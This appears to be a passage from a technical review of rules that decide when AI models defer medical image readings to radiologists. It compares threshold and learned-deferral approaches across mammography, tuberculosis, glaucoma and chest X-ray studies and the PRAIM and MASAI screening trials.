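Either the raters or Sonnet had the right answer on 78.0% of Shi and colleagues' questions, so a perfect rule would have gained almost 13 points over Sonnet alone. But across the 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing that the researchers tested, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model, even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

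The rules tested included simple thresholds, so the result counts against thresholds as well. Other rules compared the model's confidence with the raters' confidence, which a referral system would not have before referring a case. The raters' errors were also harder to predict than the models' errors. The area under the ROC curve for separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for the level of agreement among the raters.

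Radiologists' errors are harder to predict in screening because data are scarce. Suppose radiologists find 90% of one kind of cancer and 80% of another. With 100 readings of each kind, the standard error of the observed difference is 5 points, so the real 10-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Finding 100 cancers of each kind takes records from about 22,000 screened women, even if the two kinds are equally common and researchers already know which kinds to compare.

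Measuring the overall overlap in errors can take as much data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinicians are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. A model passes only if the audit rules out a higher ratio with reasonable confidence. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors are independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000.

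In principle, a learned rule reduces to a threshold when nothing in the cases predicts human errors. But a real training set will contain accidental patterns, and the rule may learn them instead. This probably happened in the overfitting test described earlier. Jitkrittum and colleagues had given the dog specialist 8% of the other images, which made its advantage less predictable.

The choice therefore depends on whether human accuracy varies across cases by more than the typical error in estimating it. In the example with groups A, B and C, human accuracy averages 89.4%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points across cases. A threshold in effect assumes this average for every case. Estimates would be more accurate than that assumption if they were typically wrong by 5 points, but less accurate if they were wrong by 20. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the learned rule's expected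 loss exceeds the optimal rule's by at most twice the root-mean-square error in the estimated human advantage. This bound is loose, since an error of 5 points still allows up to 10 extra mistakes per 100 cases.

Either the threshold or a learned rule can lead to more errors. If the humans are poor at group C, using the threshold leads to 34 more errors than referring group B. If they are right on 95% of cases in every group, but a learned rule is based on a mistaken estimate that they are poor at C, the rule refers group B and leads to 30 more errors than the threshold.

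A learned rule can also be useful without predicting every mistake. In the example, it only has to reflect that the humans do badly on group C. Fifty readings from that group would give an estimate of 65% with a standard error of about 7 points, enough to distinguish it clearly from 95%. Large differences between groups that a hospital can name in advance, such as age bands or types of scan, are therefore much easier to use than differences that a network must detect in the images.

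## Retrospective comparisons on screening data

The largest tests of referral rules on medical images are retrospective. Researchers apply a rule to old images whose correct diagnoses they already know, and when the rule refers a case, they use the decision a radiologist recorded at the time. This lets them test a rule on images from tens of thousands of women without putting anyone at risk, but no radiologist in such a study works with the system.

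Four studies supply most of the evidence. None directly tests whether a rule that learns from human errors beats a threshold that ignores them. A direct test would compare the two using the same model and the same referral rate. Each study makes a different comparison, so their main results can't be ranked against each other.

### Two cut-offs on German mammograms

Leibig and colleagues had 1,193,197 mammography exams from eight German screening sites. They developed their model on exams from six sites and kept the other two for an external test with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams. Cancers were more common in the test data than in real screening, so the researchers weighted the cases to restore the usual proportions.

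The researchers chose the two cut-offs on a separate validation set. For each candidate pair, they calculated the accuracy of the whole system, using the radiologists' recorded decisions for scores between the cut-offs and the model's answers for the rest. They then picked the pair with the best trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. In use, the rule needs only the model's score, but the radiologists' errors helped determine the cut-offs, so the study does not test a threshold set without regard to human errors.

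At the external sites, the system's sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than a single radiologist's, and its specificity was 1.0 point higher. The model correctly cleared 63.0% of exams without a radiologist. Among 10,000 women of whom 90 have cancer, the system would flag about two more cancers and about 100 fewer healthy women than the radiologist. When the model decided every case alone, it did worse than the radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%.

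The system needs both cut-offs to improve on the radiologist in both sensitivity and specificity. Below the lower cut-off, the model clears every woman, including some whom the radiologist would have flagged, which can raise specificity but not sensitivity. Above the upper cut-off, the model flags every woman, which can raise sensitivity but not specificity.

The researchers reported results for 16 pairs of cut-offs, seven of which significantly improved both measures at the external sites. The table shows five of the 16. Its first two columns describe where each cut-off fell on the validation data.

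| Cancers above lower cut-off | Normal exams below upper cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| 95% | 97% | 89.0% | 94.5% | 73.8% |
| 97% | 98% (main result) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| 99% | 99% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 44.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| Radiologist alone | | 87.2% | 93.4% | |

Between the first and fourth rows, only the lower cut-off changes. The model clears far fewer women and sends more to radiologists. Sensitivity rises by 2.8 points, but specificity falls by 1.9 because the radiologists flag some healthy women whom the model would have cleared. Between the first and second rows, only the upper cut-off changes. Sensitivity rises by 2.2 points and specificity falls by 1.4, with no extra work for the radiologists.

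The study's main weakness is that it includes only cancers that screening detected, so the two original readers together found all of them by definition. A radiologist's sensitivity of 87.2% means that one reader found 87.2% of the cancers that double reading found. The other reader had already caught the extra cancers that the system flagged, so double reading would have found them anyway.

The data omit cancers that both readers missed. The model's score doesn't rise if it flags such a cancer or fall if it clears one, so the result could overstate or understate its performance. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers in a double-reading service could use the system, which would save more work. But if both relied on the same model, neither would see a cancer that it had wrongly cleared. The researchers say that a study of this arrangement should include interval cancers, which are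 diagnosed between screening rounds.

Vara, the company behind the model, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the model.

### An uncertainty cut-off compared with double reading

In a later Dutch study that used double reading as its standard, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested a rule on 41,469 exams from Utrecht, including 332 screen-detected cancers and 34 interval cancers. The Radiological Society of North America describes the results in a press release, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

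Verboom's model gives each exam a probability of cancer and a separate uncertainty score. If the uncertainty is low, the model decides alone whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The researchers set the cut-offs using data from half the women and tested the rule on the other half. They tried eight uncertainty scores, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading*. The best was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region of the image.

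Radiologists had to read 61.9% of the exams, and the model would have made 19% of the recall decisions without them. The system recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 and detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for double reading. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.96 on exams with low uncertainty and 0.87 on the rest.

Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the study's high-uncertainty exams. This overlap in errors doesn't make the threshold wrong, since the ranking condition can still hold. The unchanged detection rate suggests that the rule did little harm, but the study didn't compare it with a learned rule, so it can't show whether different referrals would have found more cancers.

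*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* notes that the exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The researchers also did not measure reading time. If exams with high uncertainty take longer to read, reading 38% fewer exams would save less than 38% of the radiologists' time.

### CoDoC on British and American mammograms

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on three mammography data sets. The British test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Unlike the German data, it therefore included cancers that both readers had missed.

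The researchers tried referring cases to the first reader alone and to the full process of double reading with arbitration. For each option, they tuned one version of CoDoC to improve sensitivity and another to improve specificity.

| British test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
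| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row is the strongest result. Compared with double reading, this version found about three more of the 414 cancers and recalled about 200 fewer healthy women, while the average number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The claim that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% also comes from this result, but the share of healthy women recalled in the table falls from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about 20%.

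Some of the other claims depend on what counts as equal performance. The researchers treated a result as no worse than another if a statistical test ruled out a drop of more than 5 percentage points. That margin is generous for screening, because a 5-point drop in specificity from 96.1% would more than double the number of healthy women recalled.

The specificity-tuned version with the first reader shows why the margin matters. It used only 15% of one reader's workload, and the researchers describe it as more accurate than double reading. But the percentages in the table imply that it found about 13 fewer cancers and made about 100 fewer false recalls, a trade that many screening programs would reject.

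The sensitivity-tuned version with double reading found about 14 more cancers than double reading alone but recalled about 250 more healthy women.

The test set from NYU Langone Health, one of the American data sets, had 7,074 exams. CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologist's 84.5% to 90.9% and kept sensitivity at 96.7%, while roughly halving the number of exams a radiologist had to read. However, the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so 96.7% corresponds to 29 out of 30. Missing one more would have lowered sensitivity by more than 3 points.

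The radiologist's high sensitivity at NYU is also partly due to the definition of cancer, which required a positive biopsy within 120 days of the exam. A cancer that nobody noticed at the time would rarely lead to a biopsy that soon. The British researchers counted cancers for 39 months, and the first reader's sensitivity was only 62.7%.

### CoDoC compared with threshold search

When Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with threshold search, CoDoC did better only on the NYU mammograms, where tuning cases were scarce. The exact number is unclear because the CoDoC preprint gives the size of the NYU tuning set as 7,074 exams in one place and fewer than 1,000 cases in another. It also gives the number of cancers as 26, which is more informative because sensitivity depends only on the cancers. Moving a cut-off past a single cancer can change sensitivity on the tuning set by almost 4 percentage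 points, so it makes sense that smoothing would help.

Both methods in this comparison use the radiologists' recorded decisions to set their cut-offs, so the comparison does not test thresholds against learned deferral or show whether those decisions were worth collecting.

### Five tuberculosis products

CoDoC's evaluation on tuberculosis screening data shows that the benefit of referral depends on the AI model. The data came from 23,954 people at three screening centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone had a chest X-ray and an Xpert test, which detects tuberculosis bacteria in sputum and served as the reference diagnosis. Three radiologists and five commercial AI products read the X-rays independently. The X-rays were meant to identify who needed an Xpert test, so a false positive would lead to an unnecessary test. Dvijotham and colleagues split the data evenly into training and test sets.

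All five products were significantly more accurate than the radiologists. For three of the products, referring some X-rays to a radiologist still raised specificity without a significant loss of sensitivity.

| Product | Specificity alone | Specificity with CoDoC | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | X-rays per human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 68.3% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 2.9 |
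| 2 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 62.7% | 67.7% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 3.8 |

A less accurate reader can therefore still be useful on some cases, as with the retinal photographs in Raghu and colleagues' study. Using CoDoC with these three products would have increased the share of avoided Xpert tests by an average of 6 percentage points.

CoDoC didn't improve on the other two products, the most accurate of the five. Even a rule fitted to the test cases gained almost nothing for these two, so more tuning data would not have helped.

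*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a CoDoC-style decision model for grading liver scarring on CT scans. Strengths were more clearly divided in this study, with radiologists better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the AI model better at early scarring. The combined system reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. The scans came from patients with suspected liver disease, who differ greatly from a screening population, where most people are healthy.

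### New sites and new readers

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC at an American screening center whose patients were not in the mammography model's training data. The center screened women every year and had one radiologist read each exam, with access to tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The model, trained on British and other American mammograms, performed worse there.

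CoDoC improved on both the model and the radiologist. It raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 6.9 points or specificity by 3.2 points, depending on how the researchers tuned it, and reduced the number of human readings by 55%. The gain in sensitivity was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 13.2 points.

For this test, the researchers refitted CoDoC on 8,783 cases from the new center, including 139 cancers. The result therefore shows that a hospital can repair a referral rule with local records, but not that a rule fitted in Britain would work unchanged in America. The researchers report that CoDoC beat both the model and the radiologist after tuning on only 40 cases. At the center's cancer rate, 40 randomly chosen cases would usually contain one cancer or none, so the 40 they used were probably not a random sample.

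CoDoC was also tested on British readers whose decisions had not been used to tune it. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, with average gains of 5.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. A deferral rule based on some readers' pooled errors can therefore work for other readers in the same program.

Leibig and colleagues instead kept their cut-offs unchanged at the two external sites, where both the women and the radiologists were new to the system. Sensitivity rose less than on the internal test set (2.6 percentage points compared with 4.0), while specificity rose more (1.0 compared with 0.5). But all the sites belonged to the same national program, so this was a smaller change than moving from Britain to America.

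### Trained rules and uncertainty scores for glaucoma

Only Wundram and Baumgartner's study, of the four main ones, directly compares learned deferral with uncertainty thresholds. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and held back 10% for testing. They compared two trained deferral rules with five uncertainty scores: the plain softmax probability, an ensemble, MC dropout, a Bayesian neural network and SWAG. SWAG fits a probability distribution to the weights a network passes through during training, then draws several versions of the network from that distribution.

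The researchers measured balanced accuracy on the images each method did not refer. A good method should refer the images that the model would get wrong, so this accuracy should rise with the referral rate. It rose for the softmax probability, the Bayesian network and SWAG, but fell steadily for MC dropout. Wundram and Baumgartner applied dropout only near the end of the network, so the repeated runs shared almost all of their computation, which may have made the differences between runs a poor signal of error.

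Both trained rules did well at low referral rates, but accuracy on the kept images began to fall at a referral rate of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. One rule referred mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. Small changes in the penalty for referral caused large changes in the referral rate. The researchers had to train ten versions of each rule to cover a range of rates, and few of those versions had high referral rates.

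The thresholds were also hard to set in practice. Most uncertainty scores were close to zero, so a small change in the threshold sometimes sent every image to a human. Useful thresholds for the Bayesian network would have differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. A hospital with a referral quota could avoid most of this, because it only needs to rank the images by score.

#### No human errors in the training

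The study's results say little about learning from human errors because neither trained rule used any. With β as a constant that the researchers chose, the loss for the two-stage rule was

loss = −log(output for the true answer) − β × log(output for "defer")

This is Mozannar and Sontag's loss with β in place of [M = Y], which records whether the human was right. The ideal version therefore refers a case when p_max is below β, however accurate the human is. With β at 0.9, this is Chow's rule with c = 0.1. The other trained rule's loss was more complicated but also used a constant in place of a record of human errors.

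The study therefore compared two ways of referring uncertain cases. One trains a network to refer them, and the other trains an ordinary classifier and sets a threshold on its uncertainty. The thresholds did better overall, which is useful evidence for a hospital that has no human readings. The study doesn't show that human readings are useless to a hospital that has them.

The fixed comparison between p_max and β may also explain why the trained rules were so sensitive to the cost setting. If a model gives most images a p_max above 0.97, almost the whole range of referral rates corresponds to values of β between 0.97 and 1. A slight change in β then changes the referral decision for thousands of images.

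#### What accuracy on kept images misses

Balanced accuracy on the kept images doesn't include the doctors' answers, so it may underrate the rule that referred mainly images with glaucoma. The table compares two hypothetical rules on a test set with 300 glaucoma images, assuming that both refer the same total number of images and that doctors recognize 90% of the glaucoma images they receive.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
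|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma images referred | 200 | 50 |
| Found by doctors | 180 | 45 |
| Glaucoma images kept | 100 | 250 |
| Found by model | 30 (30% of those kept) | 140 (56% of those kept) |
| Found by whole system | 210 (70%) | 185 (62%) |

Rule A looks much worse on the images it does not refer but detects more glaucoma. Wundram and Baumgartner reasonably call the real rule's behavior an unwanted shortcut, since the training objective was to refer likely errors. Whether this behavior would harm patients depends on the doctors' accuracy, which the study did not measure.

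The same method did well in an earlier study by its developers, *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022), which tested it on chest X-rays and other medical records. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it referred 36% of patients, while learned deferral without uncertainty information referred 69% to reach the same F1 score. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. Uncertainty scores can therefore be useful as inputs to a learned rule as well as alternatives to one.

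#### Blur, noise and a different camera

Wundram and Baumgartner expected trained rules to cope worse with unfamiliar images, so they repeated the test on blurred and noisy photographs. Blur made little difference to most methods, but on noisy images only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as they should. The softmax probability, which had worked on normal images, was no longer reliable. The two-stage rule lost accuracy on noisy images at every referral rate, so it was referring images the model would have classified correctly. With the other trained rule, lowering the cost of referral sometimes reduced the number of referrals.

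The researchers also tested the models on photographs from a camera that had not supplied any of the training images. Every model failed, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.41 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance), so they did not test referral on these photographs. The results on artificial noise favor some of the uncertainty scores, but the study provides no evidence on which approach works better after a real change of equipment.

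### Chest X-rays with real readers

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained referral rules on radiologists' actual answers. Their main data set, Collab-CXR, has 324 chest X-rays read by up to ten radiologists, with and without help from an AI model. They looked at 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, and kept the AI model fixed.

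Each radiologist had read different X-rays, so there were too few readings per radiologist to train a rule for each one. Sun and colleagues therefore pooled the radiologists' answers into those of a single artificial reader. Pooling hides differences between radiologists, and a pooled answer may be more accurate than that of the one radiologist who would receive the case in practice.

The AI model was right on 92.0% of findings, the unaided reader on 91.9% and the reader with AI help on 92.3%. Standard learned deferral, which chose between the model and the unaided reader, reached 92.0%. A version that could also refer a case to the reader with AI help, an option the researchers call "guidance", reached 97.5% and referred 38.2% of cases.

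The researchers suggest that standard deferral failed because the rule overfitted the small data set. But another of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A rule with the guidance option also reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding. Such a rule treats every X-ray alike, so it is a list of 14 choices, one for each finding. Learning to choose between two options for each finding should be easier than learning to choose among three, yet the version with two options gained nothing. A gain of more than 5 points from 324 images needs confirmation on a larger set of real readings.

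A rule based only on the name of the finding would also save less work than one might expect from the 38.2% figure. If the rule refers fractures, a radiologist has to open every X-ray to answer the fracture question.

Simple methods did better than the formal theory would suggest. The best rule was a small network trained to predict whether each option would be right, while a network trained with a consistent surrogate loss reached at most 94.4%. Adding image features generally did not help the small network and often made it worse, probably because there were too few images. Some versions also used the reader's answer as an input, which a real system would not have before referring the case, but the best result did not depend on it.

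Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger data sets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. These had real readings by unaided radiologists, but the team simulated the answers of the AI model and of readers with AI help by changing correct answers to wrong ones at a rate that depended on the finding.

| Data set | AI model | Unaided reader | Reader with AI help | Standard deferral | Deferral with guidance option |
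|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert (partly simulated) | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR (partly simulated) | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Standard deferral beat the model and the readers on both of these data sets. But simulated errors that depend on the finding give a deferral rule a regular pattern to learn, as the simulated experts did in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Standard deferral failed on the only fully real data set.

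The study did not include a plain threshold on the model's uncertainty, so it can't show whether the radiologists' answers improved on such a threshold. The closest evidence comes from Mozannar and colleagues' earlier tests on chest X-rays, where a threshold and the best learned rules differed by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

### The comparison that is still missing

A direct test would apply two referral rules to the same fixed model and the same past exams with radiologists' decisions. The first rule would refer the 20% of exams with the highest expected loss according to the model alone. The second would also use the radiologists' past errors to choose its 20%. Researchers would then compare how many cancers the model and radiologists together missed under each rule, and how many healthy women they recalled. Both rules would refer the same share of exams because otherwise one could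 look better simply by sending more cases to radiologists.

*RetinaGuard* (2026), a paper on screening for several eye diseases, says that most earlier work did not test whether richer evidence is better than uncertainty for choosing which cases to refer when the referral rate is held fixed. It makes this comparison using evidence from image quality, explanations and checks of the model's answer, but does not use records of human errors.

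Suitable mammography data already exist. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses CSAW-CC, a public Swedish data set of 873 women with cancer and 7,850 without. The data set records two radiologists' separate decisions and their joint decision. If each radiologist missed 13% of the cancers, as in the German data, there would be about 110 missed cancers per radiologist to learn from, compared with about a dozen in 10,000 ordinary screening exams.

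Other methods use human records without training a referral network. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that lists the answers that remain plausible for a case, then picks the expert who is best at telling those answers apart. On skin lesions and everyday photographs, the method needed up to 91.3% fewer labelled cases per expert than learned deferral and maintained accuracy when data were scarce. A full comparison for screening should include such a method, because it might keep much of the benefit of human records with less labelling.

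| Study | What it compared | Whose errors shaped the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues, mammograms | Two cut-offs with a single radiologist | Model's and radiologists', through the choice of cut-offs | Sensitivity up 2.6 points, specificity up 1.0 point, 63.0% of exams correctly cleared by the model |
| Dvijotham and colleagues, British mammograms | CoDoC with double reading | Model's and radiologists' | Specificity up 0.8 points at similar sensitivity, with about a third of the readings |
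| Dvijotham and colleagues, NYU mammograms | CoDoC with threshold search | Model's and radiologists', for both methods | CoDoC better with few tuning cancers |
| Dvijotham and colleagues, tuberculosis | CoDoC with each of five AI products alone | Model's and radiologists' | Better for three products, almost no possible gain for two |
| Wundram and Baumgartner, glaucoma | Two trained rules with five uncertainty scores | Model's only | Most uncertainty scores better on kept images, MC dropout worse |
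| Sun and colleagues, Collab-CXR | Learned deferral with the model and pooled readers | Model's and pooled radiologists' | 92.0% for standard deferral, 97.5% with the guidance option, 92.3% for the best baseline |

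## What happens when readers work with the rule

Radiologists may decide referred cases differently under a new rule than they did in the old records, but retrospective studies assume their decisions would be the same. A radiologist who reads only referred cases sees harder images and more disease, and may also know that the model's uncertainty was high or see its answer.

A drop in readers' accuracy on referred cases matters more when the referral rate is higher. If readers become 3 percentage points less accurate on those cases, system accuracy falls by 0.03 points at a referral rate of 1% and by 1.2 points at a rate of 40%. The 1.2-point loss is almost as large as the biggest gap that Mozannar and colleagues found on chest X-rays between a threshold and the best learned rules.

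### Telling people that the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. Their rule referred the roughly 1% of photographs for which an ensemble's score fell between two cut-offs, which they had chosen using volunteers' past answers. The model was right on 57.7% of the referred photographs and 97.8% of the rest.

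The researchers then asked 198 people recruited online whether there was an animal in each of 80 referred photographs. They had chosen the 80 so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no information about the model, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's answer and 20 with both. The researchers did not tell participants that the model had deferred on all 80. The table shows how often participants were right. The figures in the last column are calculated from averages in the paper.

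| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image, but did not record how long people took. The message also helped two Serengeti specialists who took the same survey.

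Showing the model's answer lowered accuracy. On photographs the model got wrong, participants who saw only its answer were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 percentage points less than with no information. On photographs it got right, seeing its answer raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. Participants already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so its answer had less room to raise accuracy than to lower it.

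A message about deferral had a less welcome effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions most likely to mislead.

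The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so their deferral rule was far better than a real one. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct.

On the diagnoses the rule picked out, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who read that the model had deferred left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

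This may be because a clinician who sees a confident prediction for one disease and none for another settles for the predicted one. The order of the cases may also have contributed, since those without AI always came first. Whatever the cause, a simulation based on the clinicians' answers without AI would have underestimated how many conditions they missed.

### Showing radiologists a wrong answer

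Mammogram readers can miss many more cancers when AI wrongly gives an all-clear. In July 2026, Nottingham researchers under Adnan Taib reported an experiment that tracked readers' eyes as they worked with and without AI. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 false negatives and 14 false positives (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*), which amounts to four or five more misses on 14 cancers.

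AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* explains that the readers looked at these images less often and for less time. The AI was wrong on nearly half of the test set, far more than a service would tolerate, so the study measures how much harm a wrong answer does, not how often wrong answers occur in practice.

These results favor the arrangement that Leibig and colleagues simulated, in which the radiologist reads referred images without seeing the model's result. But more information can also help. In a pilot study in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024), every participant was more accurate with guidance from a language model than without it. The guidance helped people reach the right answer even on cases that the model got wrong.

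### A different mix of cases

Referral also changes how often readers encounter disease. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied several referral rules to chest X-rays. Collapsed lungs appeared in 3.21% of the training images. At a referral rate of about 10%, a threshold on the model's confidence referred 48.3% of the collapsed lungs, and a rule trained with Mozannar and colleagues' loss referred 38.1%. If the condition was equally common in the test images, it made up about 12% to 16% of the referred X-rays.

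Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and they have observed this "prevalence effect" in mammography screening. A rule that concentrates disease in the referred cases might therefore help readers find it.

Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images each into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some people saw an even split, while others saw mostly one class. Those with a skewed set were less accurate on the more common class, whichever it was, whereas the prevalence effect would have produced more errors on the rare class. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their own judgment, like students who have marked "B" five times in a row on a test.

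Most referred mammograms still come from healthy women, so this effect would add false recalls in screening. It may be weaker there because radiologists expect cancer to be rare.

Changes in reader behavior matter more for a learned rule than for a plain threshold, because a learned rule also uses the old readings to choose which cases to refer. Its choice can still be right after such changes if the human advantage is large. In the earlier example with three groups of cases, there were 78 errors when group B was referred and 112 when group C was. If referral made readers 3.5 points less accurate on B and 3.5 points more accurate on C, the totals would be 85 and 105, so B would still be the better choice. If the human advantage is only a point or two, the same change could reverse the decision.

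### Two live tests in mammography

Two large studies have tested AI scores in working screening programs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German study PRAIM. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the Swedish trial MASAI. At least one radiologist read every exam in both studies, so neither tested full referral.

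| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818 | 105,915 |
| Assignment to AI | Radiologists chose | Random |
| What the score decided | Whether a "normal" tag or an alert appeared | Whether one or two radiologists read the exam |
| Exams that no human read | None | None |
| Cancers detected per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with AI and without | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 |
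| Number of readings | No reduction | 44.2% lower |

#### Tags and alerts in Germany

PRAIM used a later version of the software that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these exams unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists therefore formed an opinion before they saw the alert, which they could accept or reject.

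The earlier simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the model. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected more than half. The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the rejected alerts included cancers.

Radiologists also overruled the "normal" tag. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose exams had the tag, and 20 of these women had cancer. If nobody had read those exams, the program would have missed the 20 cancers but spared almost 1,900 healthy women a recall.

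The researchers calculated what would happen if all exams tagged normal went unread. Radiologists would read 56.7% fewer exams, the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate would be 15.0% lower. The calculation assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions on the remaining exams as they did before, even though cancer would be about two and a half times as common in the exams they read. They found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 exams without the tag, compared with 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group as a whole.

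It would also cut reading time by less than it cuts the number of readings. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, skipping 56.7% of the exams would save about 43% of reading time.

Reader behavior also complicated the study. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist, and some read the tagged exams in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This put more of the suspicious exams in the control group. The researchers corrected for this imbalance by giving the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the readers and the tag.

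The correction made a large difference. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model. The result held up in several checks, including one that replaced the AI with a placebo, but a randomized trial would not have needed the correction.

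#### One reader or two in Sweden

In the randomized MASAI trial, software gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The control group had ordinary double reading.

The radiologists could see the score as they read. Hernström and colleagues intended this to create a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists would recall fewer healthy women when they knew that cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was more likely. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading. The trial tested the visible scores, the marks and the rule that set the number of readers together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rule.

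The 29% rise in detection came from radiologists reading differently with the AI's help. A replay of old readings could not have predicted it, because a cancer that both original readers missed stays missed in a replay unless the model can recall the woman on its own, which MASAI's model could not do.

The readers did not simply follow the score, though. They were instructed to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The AI group had 83 more recalls than the control group but only seven more false positives.

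*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, as 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more but did not establish a reduction.

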